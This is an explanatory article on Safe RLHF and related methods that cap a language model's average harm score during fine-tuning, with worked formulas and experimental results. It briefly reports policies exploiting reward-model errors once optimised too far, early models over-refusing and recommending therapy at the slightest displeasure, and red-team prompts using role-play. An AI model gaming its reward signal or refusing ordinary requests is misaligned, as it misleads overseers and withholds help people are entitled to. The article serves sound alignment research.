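# Expected-cost harmlessness constraints in the fine-tuning of language models

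## Background: fine-tuning on human preferences, and why harm became a constraint

An expected-cost harmlessness constraint limits how harmful a language model's responses may be on average. During training, a second model scores each response for harm, and the training procedure makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping the average score at or below a chosen level. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced the approach in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They built it on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and far more widely used technique that fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its responses.

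Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned to continue text. Without it, the model does little else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output of a large untuned model, Llama 3.1 405B, begins with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. The output of a fine-tuned model of the same size, Tülu 3 405B, gives Bush's name and the dates of his presidency, then stops.

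### The three steps

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version of RLHF that later work started from, and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good responses written by a team of about 40 contractors.

The next step builds a reward model, a learned function that scores how good a response is. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. To get from choices to numbers, Ouyang and colleagues, like most others in the field, relied on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability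 that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 would give 0.88, and a gap of 0 would give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so this pair adds 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

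The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. An arbitrary zero doesn't affect how responses are ranked, but it makes a limit such as "below zero" meaningless, so Dai and colleagues had to use safety labels to fix the zero point of their harm score.

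The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability toward responses that score well. The training also charges the policy for differing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood when this step began. With π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model, x for a prompt and y for a response, the objective is

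maximise over π: E[ R(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by the weight β. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give a certain response, the logarithm is 2.3, and at β = 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, that response loses 0.23 points of reward.

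Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised too far against it gets high scores but gives poor responses. The choice of β varies widely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set it to 0.001 and suspected that they could have omitted the penalty entirely. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point. The penalty also does not account for harm, since it is the same for a shift toward safer answers as for an equally large shift toward dangerous ones.

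These steps are now part of much longer recipes. In a September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and describes recent recipes that train several specialist models and merge them into one. Most experiments on harm constraints use the simpler three-step recipe and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

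### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and points out the legal risks. The other follows the instruction and is more complete and better structured, which makes it both more helpful as a response to the request and more harmful. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the point in *BeaverTails*, a dataset from the same university, with a request for a way to synthesise methamphetamine. Accuracy and thoroughness make an answer to that request both helpful and dangerous.

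InstructGPT's developers encountered the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness but put off resolving it. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training data, then asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the better response; in the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. A reward model trained on only one set did far worse than chance on the other, so the preferences it learned were close to the opposite of those it needed there.

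Combining the two kinds of judgement into one score hides the conflict between them without resolving it. Suppose annotators must pick one overall winner between the two answers to the serial-killer question. If half of them put safety first and the other half put completeness first, the Bradley-Terry model gives the refusal and the instructions equal scores. If seven in ten put safety first, the refusal leads by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A clear soup recipe would get the same lead over a muddled one if seven in ten readers preferred it. The scores alone therefore don't show whether a response lost because it was unclear or because it was dangerous.

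Annotators also struggle to combine helpfulness and safety in one judgment. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers who rated the two separately agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% of the time when they gave one combined preference. Two raters choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the difference is larger than it looks. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels themselves. They approved at least 90% of those they checked when the qualities were rated separately, but less than 80% when they were combined.

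These figures deserve some caution. In the larger BeaverTails collection, with more than 360,000 comparisons, Ji and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge the two qualities separately, but agreement was only 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about what Safe RLHF reports for the combined question. BeaverTails has no agreement figure for a combined question, so it does not refute Safe RLHF's comparison, but it shows that agreement can differ as much between two collections as between separate and combined questions. Ouyang and colleagues got 72.6% agreement from their training labelers with one overall ranking, but their prompts came mostly from customers with everyday tasks, where the two goals probably conflicted less often, and they told labelers which goal came first.

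In two studies, policies trained on separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness outperformed those trained on mixed preferences. In BeaverTails, with GPT-4 as judge, the policy trained on separate scores beat its starting model, Alpaca-7B, on helpfulness in 85.57% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 82.57%. The policy trained on mixed preferences did so in 65.07% and 68.64%. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the contrast on a new dataset with three models from the Llama family. Separate preferences again did better, but the gain in harmlessness was 0.4 percentage points on one model and 5.4 and 5.7 points on the other two. In both studies, the policies with separate preferences also trained under a harm constraint, with a harm score that drew on safety labels, so the constraint and labels may account for part of the advantage.

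There is also evidence that a single score can capture both helpfulness and harmlessness if the model is large enough. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for the two separately, then trained each reward model on the pooled data. Their models learned both, and the larger ones did so more easily. When they multiplied the weight on the harmlessness data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The case for asking people about helpfulness and harmlessness separately is therefore stronger than the case for training a separate model for each, and we cannot tell from the 7-billion-parameter experiments how much a second model would add at larger scale.

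### Harm as a limit

A pooled score does not set a point at which the policy is safe enough. Bai and colleagues saw the consequence early in their project, when many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. A reply such as "I can't answer that" earned a very good harmlessness score and was much easier to learn than being useful. Training had optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and remarked in passing that "in many cases harmlessness acts as a constraint on helpfulness".

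Safe RLHF takes that remark literally. A constrained decision problem asks for the policy with the highest average reward among all policies whose average cost stays at or below a limit. In the general theory, where it is called a constrained Markov decision process, a policy takes many actions in a row and both quantities add up along the way; Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, state it in that form. In ordinary RLHF the policy makes a single move, the whole response, so each sum reduces to one score:

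maximise over π: E[ R(x, y) ], subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ τ

C is the cost model, a learned function that gives more harmful responses higher scores, and τ is the threshold, the highest average cost allowed. The KL penalty stays in the training objective alongside the constraint. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the same idea with several safety scores, on the ground that one reward model cannot capture several human preferences. It requires the new model to beat the reference model on each score by at least a set margin.

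PPO maximizes a single objective and has no built-in way to enforce a limit. The usual remedy is to add a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and train the policy on R − λ·C, where R is reward and C is cost. λ rises while the average cost exceeds the threshold and falls, never below zero, while the average cost is under it. If a change to a response adds 2 to its reward and 1 to its cost, it raises the objective by 1 when λ = 1 and lowers it by 1 when λ = 3.

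At any given moment, the policy still trains on one mixed score. A developer who fixes the weight on harm discovers only afterwards how much harm results. With a multiplier, the developer instead sets a limit on the average cost, and training adjusts the weight to meet it. Once the policy is well within the limit, the weight falls and further caution earns little reward. This provides a protection against stock refusals that Bai and colleagues' early runs lacked.

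OpenAI later took a different approach. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which covers the training of GPT-5, describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and encourages helpfulness, including indirect help such as steering the user to a safe alternative. It is part of a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models at inference time, describes this work and lists imitation training and RLHF among its methods. GPT-5 was more helpful than the earlier model o3, safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and less severe in its remaining failures. However, the comparison is with training to refuse, so it does not show how the reward would perform against a constraint.

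### Two questions about the limit

A limit on average cost can still permit rare, very harmful responses. A hundred responses that all score 0 meet a threshold of zero, but so do ninety-nine responses at −1 and one at +99. Chua and colleagues write that for language models "even infrequent dangerous outputs are unacceptable". The basic constraint in their paper only bounds an average, so they add a separate measure of the worst outcomes to compensate. Concern about the worst outputs predates the use of constraints. Bai and colleagues saw no good reason to use the preference score directly as the reward, and expected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve a model's worst outputs.

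Like the reward model, the cost model is learned from people's choices and can go wrong in the same way. Bai and colleagues tested how long a reward model's scores stay reliable as a policy trains against them. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's mistakes. Larger reward models stayed reliable for longer. If a cost model failed in the same way, the harm it missed would not raise the average cost, so the multiplier would stay low and training would continue as if the policy had met the limit.

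## What the learned harm score measures

Safe RLHF trains its cost model on human labels of responses as safe or unsafe and on human rankings of responses by harmfulness. Neither measures how much damage a response could do, so a bound on the model's average score does not necessarily limit the average damage.

### Labels and rankings

Dai and colleagues took their two-stage annotation scheme from BeaverTails. In the first stage, a crowdworker checks a prompt and one response together against 14 categories of harm. These include terrorism, child abuse, self-harm and banned weapons, but also controversial political topics and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating. The worker labels the pair safe if it poses no risk in any category and unsafe otherwise, so the unsafe label is the same whichever category is involved.

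BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair. If a user asks how to hurt someone and the response talks the user out of it, the pair counts as safe. Ji and colleagues designed the dataset this way because a filter that scores each message separately rejects many questions that a model could answer safely.

Annotators then see several responses to the same prompt, along with their labels, and rank them once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. In BeaverTails, every safe response must rank as less harmful than every unsafe one, so the harmlessness ranking adds information only about the order among safe responses and among unsafe ones. Safe RLHF collected three to six responses for most prompts and split the rankings into pairs, so a prompt with six responses yields 15 pairs.

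In the larger BeaverTails release, agreement among crowdworkers was 81.68% on labels and 60.91% on harmlessness rankings. The workers also recorded how certain they were of each judgement, on a scale from 0 to 3, but not how bad the harm would be.

### The loss, term by term

Each training example contains a prompt x, the response that annotators ranked as more harmful (y₁), the less harmful one (y₂), and a label for each. The label s is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The cost model's loss on the example is

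−log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(x, y₂) )

and training minimises its average over all pairs.

The ranking term is the part with the difference C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂). It is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss with "more harmful" in place of "better", and it is small when y₁ scores well above y₂.

The other two parts are label terms, each computed from a single response. An unsafe response contributes −log σ(C), which shrinks as its cost C rises above 0, and a safe response contributes −log σ(−C), which shrinks as C falls below 0.

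Suppose the cost model scores the two answers to the question about becoming a serial killer, giving the instructions 2 and the refusal −1. The ranking term is 0.05, the label term for the instructions is 0.13 and the label term for the refusal is 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If the scores were swapped, the terms would be 3.05, 1.31 and 2.13, for a total of 6.49.

Training the cost model on safety labels alone would be simpler. Dai and colleagues tested this by training a policy with the raw score of a safety classifier as the cost. With GPT-4 as judge, this policy improved much less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF policy, though the comparison covers a single 7-billion-parameter model. A plausible reason is that a classifier learns little about which of two dangerous answers is worse, so the policy gets a weak signal for moving from a very bad answer to a less bad one. Without the labels,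 the cost model has no meaningful threshold between safe and unsafe answers for the multiplier to adjust to, and Dai and colleagues note that the method then reduces to a fixed weight on harm.

### The score as a probability

Dai and colleagues justify the label terms with an imagined response, y₀, that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. An unsafe label then works like a comparison in which annotators found y more harmful than y₀. The Bradley-Terry model gives that outcome the probability

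P(y more harmful than y₀) = σ( C(x, y) − C(x, y₀) ) = σ( C(x, y) − 0 ) = σ( C(x, y) )

A safe label is the opposite outcome, with probability σ(−C). The label terms are therefore ordinary comparison losses against a hypothetical response that needs no text.

They are also the standard loss for training a classifier with two classes. Suppose a fraction q of annotators would label a certain response unsafe. Since σ(−C) = 1 − σ(C), the average label loss on that response is

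−q · log σ(C) − (1 − q) · log( 1 − σ(C) )

and it is lowest when σ(C) = q. The label terms thus push σ(C) toward the probability that an annotator labels the response unsafe, and C toward the logarithm of the odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). If seven in ten annotators would label a response unsafe, its cost should be about 0.85.

| Cost C | Estimated probability of an unsafe label, σ(C) | Odds, unsafe to safe |
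|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 1 to 148 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,026 to 1 |

Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in the first of their three rounds of training and at −3 in the other two. A response that scores −3 has an estimated 4.7% chance of being labeled unsafe. For a policy whose average score is −3, the average chance can be higher, because many very low scores can offset a few high ones.

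The probability is only approximate because the ranking term also affects the score. Suppose 70% of annotators would label response A unsafe, 50% would label response B unsafe, and all would rank A as more harmful. The label terms alone would give estimated probabilities of 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. Adding the ranking term changes the estimates that minimize the loss to about 0.82 and 0.38.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the distortion can be large enough for safe responses to be scored as unsafe. When annotators compare two harmless responses, the ranking term raises the cost of the slightly less safe one. A set of k responses supplies k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons should outweigh the labels as k grows. Pandit and colleagues give an example of this misclassification with as few as five responses.

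That count does not fit Safe RLHF's loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it. The loss attaches two label terms to every pair, so five responses give ten comparisons and twenty label terms, and the ratio is the same for any number of responses. Suppose the highest-scoring safe response to a prompt has reached a score of 0. In each pair, its label term pushes the score down with strength 1/2. A comparison with another safe response pushes it up with strength at most 1/2, and a comparison with an unsafe response pushes it further down. So if the model could set each score independently, rankings that respect the labels could not keep a safe response above 0. A real cost model scores every response with one network, so it can't set scores independently, and it does misjudge some safe responses. The imbalance that Pandit and colleagues describe would explain those errors only if the loss counted each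 label once.

A penalty on the squared score causes a smaller distortion by pulling every cost toward 0. Dai and colleagues added it in the second and third rounds, with a weight of 0.01, to stabilise training. If every annotator labels a response unsafe, the label term alone would raise its cost without limit. With the penalty, the two terms balance at a cost of about 3, which corresponds to an estimated probability of about 95% that the response is unsafe, although the ranking term can push the cost higher.

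### Why a cost of 10 is not twice the harm of 5

Raising a response's cost from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.7 percentage points to the predicted probability of an unsafe label, but multiplies the odds of that label by 148. Neither change measures the amount of damage, so a response with a cost of 10 is not twice as harmful as one with a cost of 5.

The ranking term doesn't supply that amount either. When two responses to one prompt have costs of 5 and 10, the model predicts that 99.3% of annotators would pick the second as more harmful. That figure describes how predictable the choice is. Nearly everyone would say that a reply with three insults is worse than a reply with one, and that a working recipe for a nerve agent is worse than a vague one, so the gap in cost could be the same in both cases.

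Annotators also compare only responses to the same prompt. A guide to shoplifting and a recipe for a nerve agent answer different prompts, so annotators never rank one against the other. Both have the label +1 in the training data. If annotators are equally sure that each is unsafe, the label terms push both toward the same score. The shoplifting guide could score higher, perhaps because its wording is closer to that of other unsafe training examples. A catastrophic answer therefore need not score much higher than a less harmful one.

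The first round of Safe RLHF and the BeaverTails data both used answers from Alpaca-7B, and in the smaller BeaverTails release those answers averaged about 61 words. Few answers that short from a model that small could help anyone cause a disaster. A cost model trained on them has to extrapolate when a stronger policy produces a far more harmful answer.

The lack of a unit also affects ordinary training, because the multiplier weights every point of cost equally. Lowering one response's cost from 5 to 4 improves the training objective as much as lowering another's from 0.5 to −0.5. The first change reduces the estimated probability of an unsafe label only from 99.3% to 98.2%, while the second reduces it from 62% to 38%, which makes the response probably safe.

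Pandit and colleagues use a cost that is easier to interpret. They fine-tuned a classifier on 2,500 prompts and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and the cost is its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a response is unsafe. If the classifier is well calibrated, the average cost is the expected share of unsafe responses, so a threshold of 0.05 allows about one in twenty. But this scale leaves even less room to reflect severity, because the cost can't exceed 1. Pandit and colleagues label anything that could assist misuse as unsafe, so a mildly risky tip and a catastrophic one would both score close to 1 if the classifier recognised them as unsafe.

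### Where zero comes from

A cost model trained only on rankings would have an arbitrary zero, as the reward model does, and that zero could differ from prompt to prompt. Since annotators compare responses only within a prompt, adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 4 from every score for another would not change any predicted choice. It would, however, change a policy's average cost, and could therefore change whether the policy meets a threshold of 0. The label terms in Safe RLHF prevent such shifts because they would make the model fit the labels worse.

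Two later methods train, or appear to train, the cost model without label terms. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) introduced HC-RLHF, which uses held-out prompts to check, with a stated confidence, that the average cost is under the limit. They use only the ranking term because, they argue, the label terms "artificially inflate" the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. Yet in their plots they still count every response with a cost above 0 as harmful, and they also test thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. With no labels in the loss, nothing in training places 0 at the border between safe and unsafe responses, and a threshold of −4 is no easier to interpret.

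The position of zero could depend on the random starting values of the network's last layer and the path that training takes. A penalty on squared scores, like the one in Safe RLHF, would instead shift the scores so that their average over the training data is 0. Zero would then mean "about as harmful as the average training response". In the larger BeaverTails release, 55.36% of the labels are unsafe, so this zero might fall near the real border between safe and unsafe responses. In a dataset with one unsafe response in ten, it would probably fall among the safe ones.

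The other method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe training RAD's cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry objective, but also say they follow Safe RLHF's modelling procedure. They found that the reference model's average cost was about 0. Because they required RAD to improve on that model by 10, they set Safe RLHF's threshold to −10 to make the comparison fair.

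Even without labels, a harm constraint makes sense as a demand relative to a reference model. When two policies answer the same prompts, any constant added to the scores for a prompt cancels in the difference between their averages. The one-shot method from the background section also sets its limits as margins over the reference model. But such a margin does not determine the absolute level of harm. A policy that improves by 10 on a very dangerous reference model could still be dangerous, and one that improves by 10 on a nearly harmless model may have given up helpfulness for little gain.

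A margin of 10 is also much larger than human rankings can support. If every comparison in BeaverTails were equally hard, 60.91% agreement would mean that each annotator picked the majority's choice about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. Real gaps vary because some comparisons are much easier than others, but a gap of 10 implies that about 22,000 annotators would choose one response for every one who chose the other. Gaps that large come mostly from how the network extrapolates.

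The choice of zero also affects reported results. The RAD experiments use the cost model itself to classify responses as safe, which gives a safe share of 55% for the reference model and 93% for Safe RLHF. If the classification depends on whether a cost is above or below 0, adding 2 to every cost would lower both shares without changing any predicted ranking or the difference in average cost between the policies.

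### Severity labels and the cost model

Ji and colleagues at Peking University gave each unsafe prompt-response pair in their PKU-SafeRLHF dataset one of three severity levels. They drew on film and video game ratings, emergency management and the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic. The dataset, published at a 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has about 265,000 pairs from 44,600 prompts. It extends the list of harms to 19 categories, including human trafficking, environmental damage and threats to national security.

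| Level | Typical impact | Response needed | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social effect, within the law | Simple personal measures | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, including death | Government or professional agencies | 72.5% |
| Severe | Large-scale casualties, economic loss or environmental damage, usually to groups | National or international resources | 14% |

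GPT-4 proposed a label and an analysis for each pair, and human annotators revised them. The levels are so coarse that a response that helps someone kill one person belongs in the same level as one that helps a street dealer sell drugs. Unlike a safe/unsafe label, though, they separate harm to a few people from harm to a great many.

Ji and colleagues used these levels to train a moderation classifier, a separate model that checks conversations and can trigger different measures for different levels. Its overall accuracy was 85%, but it caught only 64% of severe cases, compared with 85% of moderate ones. The project's cost model learned from rankings and from labels of +1 and −1, as in Safe RLHF, so a pair with minor harm and a pair with severe harm get the same label.

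Severity can still influence the cost indirectly, since annotators may rank a severe answer as more harmful than a moderate one. The guidelines require a ranking even when both answers have the same severity level. In one published example, two answers about stealing classified data from a government database are both severe, but annotators judged one less harmful. The rankings order answers to the same prompt but don't show how much worse one answer is than another.

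There is some evidence that the cost follows severity on average. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade prompts and responses on a four-step safety scale, where grades 1 to 3 count as unsafe and grade 4 as safe. The cost rose as the grades got worse, and a cost of 0 fell between grades 3 and 4. This supports the zero point of a cost model with label terms, and it shows that the score carries more information than a safe-or-unsafe label. However, a four-step scale only orders responses, so it cannot show whether a cost of 10 goes with twice the damage of a cost of 5 or a thousand times as much.

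The cost models in Safe RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, HC-RLHF, RAD and Certifiable Safe RLHF all learn from rankings, safe/unsafe labels or both, and none learns from severity levels. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 penalised unsafe output in proportion to its severity, which shows that severity can be used in training. However, that penalty was part of a reward, not a limit on average cost.

A severity-based constraint would need a cost for each level of harm. Suppose the cost is 0 for a safe response, 1 for a minor harm, 10 for a moderate harm and 1,000 for a severe harm, and the average cost must stay at or below 0.5. If all other responses are safe, the limit allows one moderately harmful response in 20 or one severely harmful response in 2,000. Raising the cost of a severe harm to 100,000 would allow only one in 200,000. The labels "minor", "moderate" and "severe" do not determine these costs, so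 the developer would have to decide how many moderate harms are as bad as one severe harm.

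## Safe RLHF: from a rule for every response to a limit on the average

Dai and colleagues did not start from a limit on average cost. They first wrote a per-response constraint, a rule that applies to every response the policy can give:

maximise over π: E[ R(x, y) ], subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

A policy breaks this rule if even one response has a cost of 0.1, however safe all the others are. Dai and colleagues say the rule is "not straightforward" to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and they replace it before training begins.

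The rule is hard to satisfy because, at each step, a language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), and therefore some probability, however small, to every possible text, including the worst. Read strictly, the rule excludes every ordinary language model, unless the software that generates the text discards improbable tokens. PPO also learns only from the responses that the policy writes during training, and nobody can check all the others. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason and notes that many earlier methods use the average instead.

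The replacement is

maximise over π: J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0, where J_R = E[ R(x, y) ] and J_C = E[ C(x, y) ] + d

The developer chooses the offset d. J_C is at or below 0 exactly when the average cost is at or below −d, so the threshold τ is −d. For example, d = 3 means a threshold of −3.

Dai and colleagues introduce d to control the probability of harmful responses. In their conference slides, they describe it as a parameter "to overshoot the constraint". A policy with an average cost of exactly 0 could still give unsafe responses about half the time, if its costs are spread evenly around 0. A positive d pushes the costs down so that fewer are above 0.

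The same limit on the average cost can allow very different shares of harmful responses, depending on how widely the costs vary. Suppose the costs follow a bell curve with an average of −3. If the standard deviation is 1.5, about 2% of responses have a cost above 0 and so count as harmful. If it is 4, about 23% do.

### The multiplier as part of the objective

To train under this limit, Dai and colleagues turn it into a problem with two opposing steps:

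minimise over π, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_R + λ · J_C

If a fixed policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive, and raising λ increases the expression without bound. If the policy has slack, J_C is negative, so the maximising λ is 0 and only −J_R is left. Minimising over policies therefore rules out every policy that breaks the limit and picks the most helpful of the rest.

Training alternates between one small step for the policy, with λ fixed, and one small step for λ, because it can't raise λ to infinity each time the policy violates the constraint.

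### One pass through the training loop

For each prompt in a batch, the policy generates two responses at a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely than they would be at a temperature of 1. The reward model and the cost model then each assign one score to each finished response.

The KL penalty comes next. Ordinary RLHF subtracts all of it from the reward. Safe RLHF subtracts half from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. If k stands for log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), the adjusted scores are

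R̂ = R − (β/2) · k and Ĉ = C + (β/2) · k

The update then combines them, with a division by 1 + λ:

(R̂ − λ · Ĉ) / (1 + λ) = (R − λ · C) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · k

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), add up to 1. When λ rises from 1 to 9, the split between reward and cost moves from 50/50 to 10/90 while the overall scale stays the same. Without the division, the same rise would make the policy's updates several times larger as well as more cautious. λ cancels out of the last term because the KL penalty is split in half.

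Relative to the reward, though, the penalty still grows with λ. The tenfold rise in a response's probability that carried a penalty of 0.23 points in ordinary RLHF carries one equivalent to 0.12 points of reward here when λ is 0, 0.23 when λ is 1 and 0.46 when λ is 3. Because λ rises while the policy breaches the limit, moving away from the reference model then requires a larger gain in reward.

PPO compares each result with an estimate of what the policy usually achieves, separately for reward and for cost, rather than using the raw scores. It makes the tokens of better-than-usual responses more likely, but limits the benefit of changing a token's probability by more than 10% in one update. Dai and colleagues add an imitation loss on the 52,000 instruction examples used to train their starting model, with a weight of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

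Finally, the training program updates λ. It keeps a moving average of recent cost scores, adds d to get an estimate of J_C, and applies

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

where α is a learning rate. The same rule without logarithms is λ_new = λ · exp(α · λ · J_C). Because the rule multiplies λ by a positive number, λ never reaches 0 or turns negative. The moving average keeps one unusual batch from jerking λ around, at the price of a delay before λ responds to a real change in the policy.

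### Four updates with invented numbers

The third round of Safe RLHF started with λ = 1, α = 0.04 and d = 3. Suppose the moving average of cost is 2, 0, −2 and −5 at the first four updates. Real costs would move more slowly.

| Update | Average cost | J_C | λ after update | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
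| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −5 | −2 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

In the first update, ln λ goes from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, which makes λ 1.22. λ keeps rising through the third update, even though the average cost is falling, because the average is still above −3. λ first falls in the fourth update.

A change to a response that adds 2 points of reward and 1.5 points of cost would raise R − λ · C by 0.5 at the start, lower it by about 0.25 after the third update, and leave it roughly unchanged after the fourth.

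The λ inside the update makes λ grow slowly when it is small and quickly when it is large. If the average cost stayed 2 points above the threshold, λ would take seven updates to double from 1 but more than 60 to double from 0.1. A policy whose average cost has long been below the threshold, leaving λ close to 0, would therefore be penalized only lightly at first if its responses became more harmful. Starting from 1, the same excess would take λ past 5 in 11 updates and past 60 in 14. The division by 1 + λ keeps the weight on cost from exceeding 1, but at λ = 60 the reward has almost no influence.

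### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, which made it useful for collecting comparisons. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy against them. The resulting policies were Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

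Each round used the previous round's policy as its reference model, so the KL penalty never measured the total distance from Alpaca-7B.

Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked their own model and added the prompts that worked to that round's set. In the conference version, these red-team prompts made up 464 of the roughly 5,000 prompts in the second round and 636 of roughly 5,000 in the third. Some attacks used role-play or asked for the advantages of something harmful. Others drew only partial refusals. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer and then discussed the merits of knives and guns.

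The responses in the training data became much safer between the first and third rounds. Annotators labelled both responses unsafe in 13,687 of about 31,300 pairs in the first round and in 1,973 of 33,300 in the third.

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers and converted the results to Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one model's answer will be preferred to the other's.

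| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +363.86 | +237.98 |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Both kinds of judge found that the model had improved in both respects, which is the experiment's main claim, but they disagreed on whether helpfulness or harmlessness had improved more.

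Safe RLHF started from a low baseline, Alpaca-7B, which had no dedicated safety training. The evaluation set included prompts written for the 14 harm categories and a tenth of the red-team prompts, so Alpaca-7B's 53.08% rate of harmful responses does not estimate how often it would cause harm in ordinary use. The crowdworkers who judged the result came from the same team that labeled the training data. Their judgments show that the policy learned that team's standard, but another team might judge harm differently.

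The threshold also dropped from 0 to −3 in the second round, when red-team prompts were added, and every round used a new cost model. The fall to 2.45% is therefore the result of the whole procedure, and it doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

### Seven fixed weights

The comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the constraint's effect. Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − ν · C with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each policy with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

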